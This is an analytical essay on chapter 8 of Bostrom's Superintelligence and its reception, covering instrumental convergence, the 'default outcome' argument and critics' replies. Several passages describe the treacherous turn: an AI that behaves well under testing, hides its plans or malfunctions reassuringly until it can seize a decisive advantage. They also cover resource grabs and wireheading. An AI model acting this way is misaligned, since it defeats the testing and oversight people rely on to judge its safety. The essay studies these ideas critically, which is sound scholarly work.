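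Some readers will know this story from *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt on a university website that leaves out the story's setting. The excerpt has "toward our doom" where the chapter mentions knives. It also omits "forms a singleton" from the definition of the treacherous turn, so its readers see an AI that strikes and then reshapes the world, with less indication of how much power that would take.

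The treacherous turn needn't involve a plan to survive. An AI might expect its programmers to replace it with a successor that has much the same goal, and so have no reason to resist being shut down. It could even malfunction in a reassuring way so that the engineers who examined it would trust the next version more. The AI also needn't be deceitful from the start. Bostrom imagines one whose final goal is to make its sponsor happy. For years it gives good answers and earns money, because those are the only methods it has. Then it works out that electrodes in the pleasure centers of the sponsor's brain would work better. If it isn't yet strong enough to get away with this, it hides the idea.

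Danaher thought this reply had a serious drawback. If good behavior is exactly what a dangerous AI would display, he wrote in Philosophical Disquisitions, then no amount of evidence could rule out a treacherous turn, and people might even have built an existentially threatening AI already without knowing it. He suspected that Bostrom would in practice discount the danger heavily after enough good evidence, but he couldn't find that qualification in the chapter.

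Such a discount is justified to the extent that an unfriendly AI would behave the same way under test as a friendly one. Suppose an inspector thinks a new AI is equally likely to be friendly or unfriendly. If both kinds would pass every test, a perfect record leaves the chance that it is unfriendly at 50 percent. If one unfriendly AI in five would fail a test, a perfect record lowers that chance to about 44 percent, and if nine in ten would fail, to about 9 percent. A system too simple to know that it is being tested can't fake the results, which partly answers Danaher's worry about existing machines, but the problem remains for systems that can plan around the test.

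Bostrom gives testing more credit in his endnotes than in the chapter itself. He writes that an AI is vulnerable at the moment it first realizes it needs to hide something, because it can't have hidden that realization in advance (p. 282). In a note to chapter 9, he accepts behavioral testing as one of several safety measures. He writes that an AI that misbehaves in development clearly has something wrong with it, though one that behaves well may not be safe (p. 283).

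### Goals that go wrong

The other obvious precaution is to give the machine a good goal. Bostrom responds to this idea with a list of *malignant failures*, meaning failures that involve an existential catastrophe. Unlike a benign failure, such as a project running out of money, a malignant failure leaves nobody able to try again, so the number that ever happen is "either zero or one" (p. 120). Only a project that got most things right could build a machine powerful enough to cause one.

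In a *perverse instantiation*, the machine achieves the goal it was given in a way its programmers would hate. A machine told to make people smile paralyzes their faces into permanent grins. If the programmers forbid it to interfere with facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. A machine told to make people happy implants electrodes or, more efficiently, copies their minds onto a computer and replays one minute of drugged bliss forever. A machine told to avoid a bad conscience removes the part of itself that produces guilt.

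Bostrom argues that a superintelligence whose final goal is to make people happy might understand what its programmers meant and still not do it, because doing what they had in mind is a different goal. This is his answer to most people's first objection, that a superintelligence would surely know what the programmers meant. Knowing would mainly help it to pretend to follow their intentions until it was too strong to stop (p. 121).

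These examples widen the second premise. On page 116 the dangerous goal was a random or reductionistic one that nobody had taken much trouble over. The programmers who ask for happiness take some trouble to choose a goal that sounds humane, and they still fail. The "special effort" that would avert the default outcome therefore has to succeed, and Bostrom thinks people will be poor judges of whether theirs has. He argues that people can persuade themselves they have solved the problem far more easily than they can solve it, though he says he isn't claiming it has no solution (p. 124).

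### A million paperclips

The second kind of malignant failure is *infrastructure profusion*. The machine turns large parts of the reachable universe into equipment for pursuing its goal, and as a side effect, people lose the future they might have had. Bostrom's simplest example is an AI with the harmless goal of evaluating the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. To find the answer, the AI converts the Solar System into computers, "including the atoms in the bodies of whomever once cared about the answer" (p. 123).

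An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible could clearly end up doing something similar. Bostrom spends more time on whether a limited goal would help, and he considers four versions.

1. **At least a million paperclips.** The AI makes a million. It can never be perfectly certain that it has, because its evidence comes from sensors and memories that might be wrong. Another batch of paperclips slightly raises the chance that the true total is at least a million, so it carries on.
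2. **Exactly a million.** More paperclips would now spoil the result, so it stops making them. But it can still count them again, inspect each one again, and build more computers to think about whether it has overlooked some obscure mistake.
3. **Between 999,000 and 1,001,000.** The target is wider and the AI is more likely to have hit it, but the chance that it has missed is still above zero, and the checking goes on as before.
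4. **A 95 percent chance of a million.** Here Bostrom changes the way the AI chooses. Instead of looking for the best plan, it accepts the first plan it finds that is good enough. The usual word for this is *satisficing*.

The first three fail for the same reason as the goal of making exactly 32 paperclips. An AI that maximizes its chance of success will do anything that raises that chance even slightly, as long as doing so has no downside for it.

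The fourth version fails for a different reason. Suppose that building one ordinary factory has a 97 percent chance of success and converting the whole galaxy has a 99.9999 percent chance. A maximizing AI would convert the galaxy. A satisficing AI would accept either plan, since both meet the 95 percent threshold, and would carry out whichever it thought of first. Bostrom points out that the first plan could be the maximizing one. The AI would then have no reason to look further, and the outcome would be as bad as before.

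Bostrom's example shows that satisficing doesn't guarantee safety, but not that a satisficing AI would probably be dangerous. That depends on the order in which the AI considers plans, and Bostrom gives no reason to think it would usually consider the extreme plan first. In a post carried by the IEET, Danaher admitted that he didn't know what to make of so many possibilities. He wrote that outlandish plans might or might not become probable once an AI is advanced enough.

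The paperclip passage also makes a stronger claim than the 2012 footnote about 32 paperclips, where the agent "could" seek unlimited resources if doing so had no relevant drawback for it. In the book, Bostrom states as fact that there is "nothing to be lost by continuing" (p. 124). He also says that the goal of making exactly a million "would result in a terminal catastrophe", but by the end of the paragraph the AI would only "quite possibly" always prefer to continue. The main exception, where a designer would presumably look first, comes on page 123, where he excludes AIs with a special kind of motivation and goals that penalize excessively wide effects on the world.

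### Mind crime

The last failure on Bostrom's list is *mind crime*, in which a superintelligence mistreats conscious simulations that it runs. To understand human psychology, it might simulate trillions of people in enough detail to make them conscious, expose them to various stimuli and delete them when it had learned enough. Bostrom says this might be equivalent to genocide, with far more victims than any in history (p. 126). The machine might also threaten to mistreat simulated people to blackmail somebody outside.

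Bostrom argues that if there could be enormous numbers of simulations, even a small chance that they can suffer deserves significant weight. He doesn't claim that creating conscious simulations is always wrong, since much depends on how they would live. He also leaves open how hard it would be to predict human behavior without making the simulation conscious (p. 282).

The chapter lists mind crime as a way to fail, but it doesn't support the argument that the default outcome is human extinction. The victims are minds that the machine has made, so mind crime could happen while humanity survived and even prospered. It also seems to depend more on a great deal of computing power than on control of the world.

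### Where the strong claims depend on power

Many of the chapter's most quotable lines come with a condition attached, and nearly always the same one.

| Page | What Bostrom claims | On what condition |
|---|---|---|
| 115 | The machine's goals would determine how humanity's "cosmic endowment" is used | It gets a decisive strategic advantage |
| 119 | "any attempt to stop it will fail" | It already has a decisive strategic advantage |
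| 120 | The damage "can easily amount to an existential catastrophe" | A misbehaving system has such an advantage, or is strong enough to gain one |
| 122 | "it is game over for humanity" | A superintelligence with one of the listed goals obtains such an advantage |
| 123 | Even wireheading "entails a policy of unlimited expansion" | The agent maximizes utility and has such an advantage |

*Wireheading*, in the last row, means seizing control of one's own reward signal and setting it to maximum. Bostrom argues that an AI that did this would not lose interest in the world, because it would still want to protect its reward and could always use more resources for that. He is again milder in an endnote, where he allows that some designs might lead to "a safe incapacitation" when the AI discovers wireheading, and says his point is that this could easily go wrong (p. 282).

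The paperclip versions don't state this condition, but they need it just as much. If people can still unplug the AI that runs the paperclip factory, its continued checking is a nuisance they can end. Quoting "game over for humanity" without the first half of the sentence turns a claim about a machine that dominates the world into a claim about machines with badly chosen goals.

In the chapter's last sentence, on page 126, Bostrom still limits his conclusion to scenarios where a machine gains a decisive strategic advantage. He says people should view any such scenario with "grave concern." This is milder than his line about extinction ten pages earlier, and it doesn't answer the question in the chapter's title.

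Chapter 9 opens with two conditionals. The summary at its head begins "If we are threatened with existential catastrophe as the default outcome", and the main text begins "If we suspect" that this is so. In both cases, Bostrom says that our thinking must immediately turn to how to prevent it. He wrote of a "plausible default outcome" on page 115 and now writes "the default outcome", which sounds much more definite, but he only supposes it here. He then asks whether people can avoid "the default outcome" and engineer "a controlled detonation". This question fits best if "default" means what happens when nobody makes a special effort.

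## Whether the thesis and the chapter's conclusion are consistent

Two statements are consistent if they can both be true. The thesis and the chapter's conclusion about existential catastrophe are clearly consistent in this sense. Whether the thesis gives a good reason to believe the conclusion is a separate and harder question.

On page 115, Bostrom names three ideas that his argument starts from, and the thesis is only one of them. A conclusion that rests on several premises will often be more alarming than any of them alone. For example, the claim that gasoline burns easily is modest. But if gasoline is also leaking across a garage floor while somebody welds in the corner, the garage could burn down tonight. A person can consistently make both the modest claim and the alarming one, because the first is a premise for the second.

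Corporations are close to a real example of agents that fit the thesis without causing an existential catastrophe. They sell very different things, but nearly all try to stay in business and get more money, better technology and better information. *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents*, the research group AI Impacts' summary of the usual case for existential risk ("x-risk") from AI, includes the objection that the argument seems to apply to corporations too, so its defenders need to explain why corporations are not such a risk. One explanation, on Bostrom's version of the argument, is that no corporation has a decisive strategic advantage, because competitors, courts and tax authorities can stop it from taking whatever it wants.

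An existential catastrophe could also happen in ways the thesis does little to predict. The machine in chapter 8 that paralyzes people's faces does so because permanent smiles are its final goal rather than a means to something else. Bostrom draws the same distinction for the paperclip AI on page 123, where the harm could come from the factories it builds or from the excess of paperclips. The thesis helps to predict only the factories, because the paperclips are the goal itself. It would still help to explain why either machine resisted being switched off. So the thesis and the chapter's conclusion are consistent, but neither guarantees the other.

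### Betz's argument map

Betz's 2017 map of the book, written in a notation called Argdown, records which claims support which others. The sentence about catastrophe on page 115 is at the center. One argument, which Betz calls the take-over scenario, supports it directly. According to this argument, a superintelligent system is likely to take control of all the resources on Earth, treat people as mere means, and so end human civilization. Instrumental convergence is one of four supports Betz gives for the take-over argument, and it has no direct link to the sentence on page 115.

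| Support | Betz's wording, in brief | Bostrom's wording, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Power | A superintelligence has the means to control any resource on Earth | The first superintelligence "might" get a decisive strategic advantage |
| Orthogonality | Cognitive abilities are largely independent of final goals | More or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal |
| Convergence | All superintelligent systems are likely to seek as many physical resources as possible | A broad spectrum of agents is likely to pursue several instrumental values |
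| Arrival | Somebody creating a superintelligence this century is a serious possibility | This is "somewhat likely" (p. vii) |

The main premises of the take-over argument in Bostrom's chapter support its conclusion only in combination, which Argdown's support lines don't show. A machine with vast power and humane goals is no threat, and neither is a greedy machine that anyone can unplug. A reader who rejects the premise about power therefore has little reason to accept the argument, however good the other premises are.

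Betz's wording of the thesis is considerably stronger than Bostrom's. Bostrom's version covers several instrumental values and a broad spectrum of agents, while Betz's covers only physical resources, which all superintelligent systems are likely to want in the largest possible quantity. This may not be a careless reading, because the take-over argument needs roughly this version. A mild preference for extra resources would not lead a machine to take over the Earth. In the book, the extra strength comes from a separate claim about a superintelligent singleton on page 114, which Betz has in effect made part of the thesis.

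The map has no separate entry for two other parts of the argument: the claim that simple goals are far easier to program than humane ones, and the leader's advantage over rival projects. Bostrom argues for that advantage in chapter 5, but Betz cites the chapter instead for the claims that somebody may well create a superintelligence this century and that intelligent systems can help to improve themselves.

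The map also has only one line from instrumental convergence, although Bostrom relies on the idea in at least three places. He uses it to predict that the pi agent would have reason to gather resources without limit and that an unfriendly AI would behave well in a sandbox. He also uses it to predict that an agent that could become the first superintelligence would be keen to improve its own mind (p. 112), which is how it might get a decisive strategic advantage. So the thesis gives some support to the premise about power as well as the one about resources.

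### What "default" could mean

Betz italicized the word "default" in his version of the conclusion, and much depends on what it means. A default outcome could be what happens if nobody makes a special effort to prevent it. It could be the most probable outcome all things considered, including the efforts people are likely to make. Or it could be only one of several plausible outcomes.

The phrase "absent a special effort" on page 116 favors the reading about effort, and so does the question at the start of chapter 9 about how to avoid the default outcome. The preface offers another small piece of evidence, where Bostrom describes "the default view" as the view that people can safely ignore superintelligence for now (p. viii). He thinks this view is substantially worse than his own, so he must mean the view people hold if nobody argues them out of it, rather than the one most likely to be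 true. Although he is discussing opinions there rather than outcomes, he is still using "default" for what happens without intervention.

AI Impacts makes this reading explicit by listing "Inaction" among the assumptions in its summary, meaning that nobody takes any further special action to reduce the risk. It assumes this because the argument is supposed to inform decisions about whether to act, "not because such efforts are unlikely". Similarly, a doctor who tells a patient that an untreated infection would probably be fatal is giving him a reason to take antibiotics, not predicting that he will die.

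It is less clear how much effort counts as special. In Bostrom's story about the treacherous turn, the researchers test their AI carefully and adjust it until the results are excellent, and everybody still dies. If that story is an example of the default outcome, the default includes a fair amount of ordinary caution, and the sentence on page 115 is a stronger claim than it first appears. Alternatively, a "special effort" might mean any effort that succeeds, but then the sentence would come close to the truism that a catastrophe could happen unless something prevents it. Bostrom doesn't draw the line in chapter 8, but he probably meant something like an effort that goes well beyond normal testing.

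Other readers have taken the claim as a forecast. A summary of the book in Quillette (2024) gives this step of the argument as "The default outcome is (very likely) doom". The steps before it in the same list don't justify "very likely", since one of them is only that the machine's final goals "may be" at odds with humanity's. (The summary also treats "orthogonal to" as meaning "at variance with", when Bostrom's point is that goals and intelligence can vary independently.)

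Parts of the book encourage a pessimistic forecast. In the preface, Bostrom writes that the control problem looks quite difficult and that people will apparently get only one chance to solve it. But he also writes that people could in principle build a superintelligence that protects human values, and would have strong reason to do so. A forecast would have to estimate how hard they will try and how often they will succeed, and chapter 8 contains no such estimate. The wording on page 115 also fits a forecast poorly. If "default" meant "most probable", Bostrom would be claiming that existential catastrophe is "a plausible most probable outcome", an odd way to say that it will probably happen.

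The words "a" and "plausible" fit better with the reading that this is one outcome among several, but that reading alone makes "default" redundant. The most natural interpretation combines it with the reading about effort, so that existential catastrophe is one of the things that could plausibly happen if nobody makes a special effort to prevent it.

This combined claim is much weaker than a forecast of doom. Someone who expects governments to force developers to be careful could accept it and still expect humanity to survive. To refute it, a critic would have to show that catastrophe is implausible even if nobody tries to prevent it. Evidence that people will try and will probably succeed would refute the forecast but not the combined claim.

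### An example with numbers

Suppose the first superintelligence has a 0.6 chance of getting a decisive strategic advantage. If it gets one, suppose there is a 0.8 chance that its final goal is harmful, absent special effort, and, if it is, a 0.7 chance that it acquires resources without limit and destroys humanity in the process. These numbers are illustrative, and Bostrom gives none. Multiplying them gives a chance of catastrophe of about 0.34.

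| Illustrative assumptions | Decisive advantage | Harmful goal | Unlimited acquisition | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate, no special effort | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | about 0.34 |
| Moderate, special effort averts half the cases | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | about 0.17 |
| High, no special effort | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | about 0.73 |
| High, special effort averts half the cases | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | about 0.36 |

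The word "likely" in the thesis applies mainly to the column for unlimited acquisition, where both 0.7 and 0.9 would count as likely, so it is compatible with a total of 0.17, 0.34 or 0.73. "Plausible" also fits every row, since few people would call a one-in-six chance of extinction implausible. Catastrophe is the most probable outcome only in the third row.

The last two rows show why the meaning of "default" matters so much. Someone who accepted the high numbers and expected a special effort to avert half the cases would think, without contradiction, that catastrophe is the probable result of doing nothing and that humanity has nearly a two-in-three chance of avoiding it.

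The example also lets us measure how much the thesis supports the conclusion. Imagine a reader who accepts the moderate numbers for power and goals but doubts that a machine with a pointless goal would take over everything. She puts the chance that it would at 0.2, which makes the chance of catastrophe about 0.10. Then she reads chapter 7, finds it persuasive, and raises the 0.2 to 0.7. Her estimate of the chance of catastrophe rises to 0.34, more than three times what it was. The thesis therefore gives the conclusion a lot of support, but even if she became certain that such a machine would take everything it could, her estimate would be only 0.48, because the other two premises would still be uncertain.

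Multiplying single numbers like this can mislead. Bates argues in *Dissolving AI Risk* that the spread of estimates matters at least as much as their central values, since most models of AI catastrophe have several separate steps. Suppose the technology is equally likely to develop in two ways. If growth is explosive, the chances for the three steps are 0.9, 0.95 and 0.9, and if it is gradual, they are 0.3, 0.65 and 0.5. The averages are still 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7. But the chance of catastrophe is about 0.77 with explosive growth and 0.10 with gradual growth, which average to 0.43 rather than 0.34 because the dangerous conditions tend to occur together.

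Some steps in Bostrom's argument may well be linked, since a very fast takeoff would make a decisive advantage more probable and also leave people less time to notice and correct a bad goal. AI Impacts says that whether its own version of the argument succeeds is "a quantitative question, not an analytical one". It thinks each premise has substantial probability, but concludes only that the whole argument has a non-negligible chance of being right.

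### Where the thesis falls short

The most serious difficulty is that the thesis doesn't establish how far an agent would pursue an instrumental value. On page 109, an instrumental value counts as convergent if it increases an agent's chances of success, even very slightly. An agent could therefore be likely to pursue such a value and still stop early. On page 116, "Is the default outcome doom?" claims that the agent has a reason to acquire unlimited resources, but this doesn't follow from the formal statement of the thesis.

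In the book, Bostrom also revises his 2012 sentence about agents with no built-in concern for survival. He changes "even agents" to "many agents", so it covers fewer agents, and he drops "to some degree", which removes the reminder that their interest in surviving might be slight.

The stronger claim on page 114 fills the gap if the agent is a singleton that always prefers a slightly better result. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* explains why this kind of maximizing matters, using the example of one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Both could get what they want if everything were a red cube, but they are probably rivals if each project might fail for lack of energy. An agent that maximizes has a reason to control anything that gives it any influence over the result, and this makes a large class of innocent-looking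 goals deadly.

Real agents may not be like that. In its summary of the usual argument, AI Impacts points out that horses pursue goals without zeal and are plausibly worth much more to people than a horse that zealously optimized for something. If developers mostly want AI systems that pursue goals as horses do, many useful systems could fit the thesis loosely and never seek unlimited resources. Bostrom excludes AIs with special kinds of motivation on page 123, but he gives little reason in chapter 8 to think that horse-like motivation would be rare.

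Another difficulty is that Bostrom makes an exception in chapter 7 for agents with rivals of similar power. He largely deals with this exception in chapter 8 by supposing that the first superintelligence gets a decisive strategic advantage. The assumption is legitimate, but it makes the argument about resources depend on the argument about takeoff speed. If several projects reach superintelligence at the same time, a critic can accept the thesis, point to Bostrom's own exception, and ask what follows for agents that have to bargain.

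A superintelligence that completely controlled the Earth might still have rivals to consider. In an endnote to his remark about unknown rivals, Bostrom mentions that a superintelligence may think it lives in a computer simulation run by another superintelligence (p. 281). Its reasons for action would then depend on its guesses about the simulation. A pi agent that suspected somebody was testing it might leave humanity alone for fear of being shut down from outside. This possibility is strange and probably not one to rely on, but Bostrom presents it as possibly important to how the examples of convergence work, and he doesn't mention it when he uses those examples in chapter 8.

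On page 108 he also adds a caveat that was not in the 2012 paper. There might be important instrumental reasons that people haven't thought of and that an agent would discover only at some very high level of intelligence, which would make superintelligent agents less predictable. This caveat is compatible with his point that more intelligent agents are better at recognizing convergent reasons, but the two affect chapter 8 in opposite ways, because a superintelligent agent is the most likely both to see every reason for taking resources and to find a reason against it that nobody has foreseen.

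Bostrom's wording is also a problem. On page 116 he says the thesis "entails" a modest claim about the pi agent, but even this follows only if that agent belongs to the broad spectrum. The formal statement doesn't list the spectrum's members, and a broad spectrum can still leave some agents out. The looser version on page 109, about "almost any intelligent agent", would come closer to closing this gap. In writing "entails", Bostrom seems to rely partly on this informal version, which he doesn't defend separately. The word he used in 2012, "suggests", was the better choice.

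John Danaher, in his series for the IEET, worries that agents able to change their final goals might not hold firmly to a bizarre one. A decisive strategic advantage partly answers this worry, because a singleton has no partners to reassure and nobody whose preferences it must respect. While the AI is still weak, however, it has strong reasons to reassure people. If they could inspect its goals, they could refuse to release it until it adopted a final goal of keeping its promises to them. It would then keep those promises after it became powerful, because its final goals would require it to. Bostrom describes this kind of binding promise in chapter 7 but doesn't consider it in chapter 8 as a way to avoid doom. It depends on people being able to check an AI's goals reliably, and the possibility of a treacherous turn gives them some reason to doubt that they can.

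### How far the chapter overreaches

None of these difficulties makes the two passages contradict each other. A defender of Bostrom can also point out that the sentence on page 115 only has to show that the risk is large enough to justify work on the control problem, because in Betz's map it supports the claim that people must solve that problem. A one-in-six chance of extinction would be more than enough. Bostrom calls his argument an outline, names two loose ends, and attaches the condition about a decisive strategic advantage to most of his strongest claims. With that condition in mind, a reader will rarely find him claiming more than his premises allow.

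The case against Bostrom is strongest on page 116, where he writes in the interim conclusion that the first superintelligence "may" shape the future, but that humanity's quick extinction "could easily" be the result. An argument can't be stronger than its weakest step, so a machine that only "may" have the power to shape the future only "may" cause extinction. But on the chapter's opening page, he wrote that the first superintelligence "might well" get a decisive strategic advantage, and with "might well" in place of "may", the conclusion is about as strong as it should be. His hedging is therefore inconsistent, which is a real but small fault in an author who says he placed his qualifiers deliberately.

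A larger fault is that he bases the step to unlimited resources on the instrumental convergence thesis, whose formal statement does not mention quantity. The support for this step comes four or five pages after that statement, in a passage about singletons with mature technology, and goes by the same general name. Philosophers have also conflated the claims. *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft paper about an imaginary superintelligent agent called Sia, takes the thesis to suggest that Sia is likely to pose an existential threat whatever she wants. This reading leaves out her decisive strategic advantage, and the same passage quotes the line about the default outcome without the word "plausible".

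Bostrom could have avoided most of this by citing the claim about singletons on page 116 instead of the thesis. He would still have needed to explain why an agent that has a reason to take everything would do so. This is easy to explain for an agent that only maximizes and that nothing can stop or penalize, because it has no reason not to. For any other agent, he would have had to say what else it cares about and how much.

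## 2014 to 2024: how reviewers and early critics reported the book

Several of the book's early reviewers and critics quoted neither passage. They described the danger in their own words and often left out the word "plausible". Some of their objections are still good, because most of the objections concern the default-outcome argument's other premises, about power and goals, rather than the thesis.

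### From "plausible" to "likely"

John Danaher considered chapter 8 the most important in the book. In July 2014, in Philosophical Disquisitions, he called its reasoning an "argument for doom" and interpreted the question in its title as whether a superintelligent AI is "likely to create an existential risk". An AI could be likely to create such a risk without being likely to cause a catastrophe, just as a new road is certain to create a risk of accidents but most people who drive on it will get home safely. Danaher's answer was also cautious, since he credited Bostrom only with an argument for thinking that superintelligence "might" create such a risk. He found Bostrom sober, and no "wild-eyed doom-mongerer".

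Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, strengthened Bostrom's claim, although he admired the book and complained that newspaper columnists kept misrepresenting it. In his outline of the book, he writes that Bostrom argues the default outcome "is likely to be catastrophic". Later, discussing chapter 8 by name, he summarizes its conclusion as "great care is needed" in designing a superintelligence's final goals. He evidently took "default" to mean what happens without such care, but his "likely" is still stronger than Bostrom's "plausible".

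Brundage partly made up for this by quoting a cautious passage from page 21 of the book, where Bostrom writes that a wide range of outcomes may have a significant chance, including extremely good ones and human extinction.

Brundage was more careful with the thesis. He paraphrased it as saying that there are "likely several sub-goals" that would be useful to a wide variety of agents. Bostrom uses "likely" for whether agents will pursue the goals, while Brundage used it for whether such goals exist, so he reported little more than the first half of the thesis. He then concluded from this and the orthogonality thesis that great care is needed, without mentioning a decisive strategic advantage at that point. Earlier in the review, he had discussed rapid takeover, said the book "hardly settles the issue" and cited three doubters. The economist Robin Hanson thought innovation was too widely distributed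 for one project to outpace the rest of the world. The researcher Katja Grace had found little evidence that spending more on a technology reliably speeds it up. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suspected that machines might hit the same wall of complexity as human brains.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis was much less friendly. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, Davis (2014) fairly summarized Bostrom as saying that the consequences "may well be" disastrous for humanity. He also noted that Bostrom never commits to a probability, but wrote that the tone of the book suggests one of "not less than 1/2".

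Davis acknowledged inferring this from the tone, and chapter 8 has enough unqualified sentences to explain why. But he didn't say whether he meant the probability if nobody takes special care or the probability in the world as it is. The default-outcome argument is only about the first. *Machine Smart*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, avoided the problem by reporting the book's conclusion as advice: "We better be damn careful" about what kind of intelligent machines we build.

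Ten years after publication, a retrospective in Quillette stated the forecast more strongly still. It reduced the book to fourteen points and gave the default outcome as "(very likely) doom". It also has Bostrom claim that the intelligence explosion "will be rapid" and that the first superintelligence "will attain" a decisive strategic advantage, where Bostrom says only that these things might happen. The article later says that doom seems "highly likely" to be the default outcome if one accepts Bostrom's premises. That conclusion is more reasonable for the premises as the article rewords them than for Bostrom's own.

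The fourteen points don't include the thesis, and this omission affects the writer's main objection, that Bostrom treats software as if it were human. The writer argues that programmers can give a program a goal, but nothing in executable code is quite like desire, so "What's missing is the seeking." Bostrom's answer is instrumental convergence, since his pi agent would seek more hardware whether or not it had anything like desire. The writer concedes that Bostrom's machine needs no hatred or feelings, but asks how a machine without feelings could value novelty or make creative discoveries. This questions whether anyone could build a superintelligence that way, but doesn't address what such a machine would do.

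### Whether any evidence could count against the claim

Danaher's main complaint was about the treacherous turn, Bostrom's idea that an unfriendly AI would behave well until it was too strong to stop. In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, Danaher compared it to a defense of belief in God. Some philosophers argue that pointless suffering, such as that of a deer caught unseen in a forest fire, is evidence against a good and all-powerful God. Sceptical theists reply that people know too little to say which suffering is pointless, since it might serve some good beyond their understanding. Danaher thought Bostrom reasoned in much the same way when he denied that an AI's good behavior in tests shows that it is safe.

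Critics of sceptical theism object that a sceptical theist who finds a bleeding child tied to a tree can't be sure that rescuing her is right, because for all he knows her suffering is necessary. Danaher saw a similar problem for Bostrom. He had already worried on his blog that a dangerous AI might exist unnoticed, and he now suggested Google's self-driving car and IBM's question-answering system Watson as candidates.

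Danaher thought this could lead to either of two conclusions. One is that the treacherous turn commits people to absurd beliefs, so they should drop or revise the idea and go back to trusting careful tests. On this view, the whole debate has "an absurdly low modal standard", meaning that people give great weight to scenarios that are merely possible. The other possible conclusion is that Bostrom is right about superintelligent deception, and people should be far more worried than he is and shut down AI research altogether. Danaher didn't choose between them, and said that legitimate concerns about AI risk "can easily survive" his criticisms.

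The comparison is helpful, but the two positions differ in one respect. A sceptical theist would not count any amount of terrible suffering as evidence against God, whereas Bostrom accepts bad behavior in tests as evidence of danger and denies only that good behavior provides much reassurance. The treacherous turn is also not a reason to think that a particular AI is unfriendly. It only removes one reason for confidence that it isn't, and how worried people should then be depends on the premises about power and goals. Danaher recognised part of this on his blog, where he pointed out that the appeal to testing refutes none of the argument's premises.

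Danaher also keeps Bostrom's qualifiers in one passage but strengthens his claim in another. He quotes the interim conclusion on page 116 with its "may", "could easily" and "would likely", and he notes that even a 5 or 10 percent risk might be enough to take seriously, given the stakes. But in his paraphrase of the thesis, a superintelligence is likely to converge on instrumental goals that are "inimical to human interests". Bostrom's formal statement has nothing about human interests. Chapter 8 is supposed to establish whether an AI's search for hardware harms anyone, but Danaher has put the harm into one of the premises.

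### The thesis in a mathematical model

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) kept closer to Bostrom's wording in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, a workshop paper for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). They wrote that certain useful goals "will likely be pursued by a broad spectrum of intelligent agents", citing the 2012 paper, although "broad spectrum" comes from the book. They took a more general warning from the book, that the impact of superintelligent systems "will not necessarily be beneficial by default", which is considerably weaker than the sentence on page 115.

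Their aim was to turn an intuitive argument into a mathematical one. In their model, the universe consists of separate regions. At each step an agent chooses an action for every region, and it can take some actions only if it has the right resources. Its utility is the sum of the values it places on the final states of the regions:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent is *indifferent* to a region if that region's term is the same whatever happens there. If an agent wants paperclips in region 1 and is indifferent to region 2, where people live, we might expect it to leave region 2 alone.

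Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for a region a *cheap lunch* if it needs some resources at first but eventually returns them and brings in new ones. Their example is building solar panels, which eventually return the energy used to make them. Suppose the agent's current plan gains nothing from region 2, and it has enough spare energy to build solar panels there. They prove that the agent does at least as well if it adds the panels to its plan. The two plans might be equally good, so this doesn't prove that the agent will build the panels. But if the extra energy lets it make even one more paperclip, the plan with the panels is better, and an agent that always picks the best plan will choose it.

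They conclude that such an agent will trade with others only while trade gains it more than taking things by force. It has an incentive to reshape the region where people live unless its utility function gives some value to what happens there, and one of their examples suggests that people might not be safe even then. They also answer the objection that nobody can predict what a superintelligence will do, by pointing out that a person playing against a powerful chess program can predict with great confidence who will win without being able to predict the program's next move.

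The proof is sound for the agent in the model, which finds the best of all feasible plans, is never harmed by extra resources, and lives in a universe where everything else responds to it according to fixed rules. This agent is much closer to the superintelligent singleton on page 114 of Bostrom's book than to the varied agents on page 109, so the model supports his strong claim about singletons better than it supports the hedged thesis. The paper includes a similar reservation: Omohundro and Bostrom were right "at least insofar as these simple models apply to reality".

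### Doubts about the machine's power

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, also quoted the thesis in the book's wording and cited the 2012 paper for it. Just before quoting it, he restated part of it as the claim that "any intelligent system will" have or develop the instrumental goal of increasing its own intelligence, omitting the thesis's qualifiers "likely" and "broad spectrum". The omission makes little difference to his objection, because he doubts that a machine could improve itself fast enough to take over the world and doesn't dispute that it would have that goal.

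In Bostrom's equation, intelligence grows exponentially if recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the system, stays constant while the system's own contribution grows with its intelligence. Benthall considered what would happen if recalcitrance rose with intelligence too, perhaps because the system finds the easy improvements first:

dI/dt = (aI + b) / (cI + d)

As *I* grows, the speed of improvement approaches the constant a/c. If this is 2 points a year, a system that has reached 100 points needs 50 years to double its intelligence and another 100 to double it again, which would give everyone else plenty of time to catch up. Benthall says Bostrom doesn't mention the possibility of rising recalcitrance. This isn't quite right, since Bostrom writes on page 76 that improvement would get harder near the physical limits of computing, "if not sooner".

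To find out whether improvement gets harder, Benthall looked at prediction, which is useful for nearly any goal. He modeled it with Bayes's rule, which specifies how an agent should revise its confidence in a hypothesis when it gets new data. The agent could apply the rule more accurately, but only until it makes no errors. It could apply the rule faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware. It could start with better assumptions, but it has no intelligent way to choose them without data. Or it could get better data, which it has to collect from the outside world. Benthall concluded that a machine can't become vastly better at prediction just by rewriting its own software.

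The weakness in this argument is that, although no machine can be perfectly accurate or infinitely fast, the limits may be far above the human level. A machine that needs hardware and data to improve also has a good reason to acquire them, as the thesis predicts, so Benthall's objection is compatible with the thesis. If he is right, several systems will probably compete for resources and none will dominate, which would weaken the first premise of the default-outcome argument. He never quotes the sentence on page 115. In his abstract he "considers and rejects the possibility" of a machine destroying humanity in this way, but in the paper he twice says that his argument isn't decisive.

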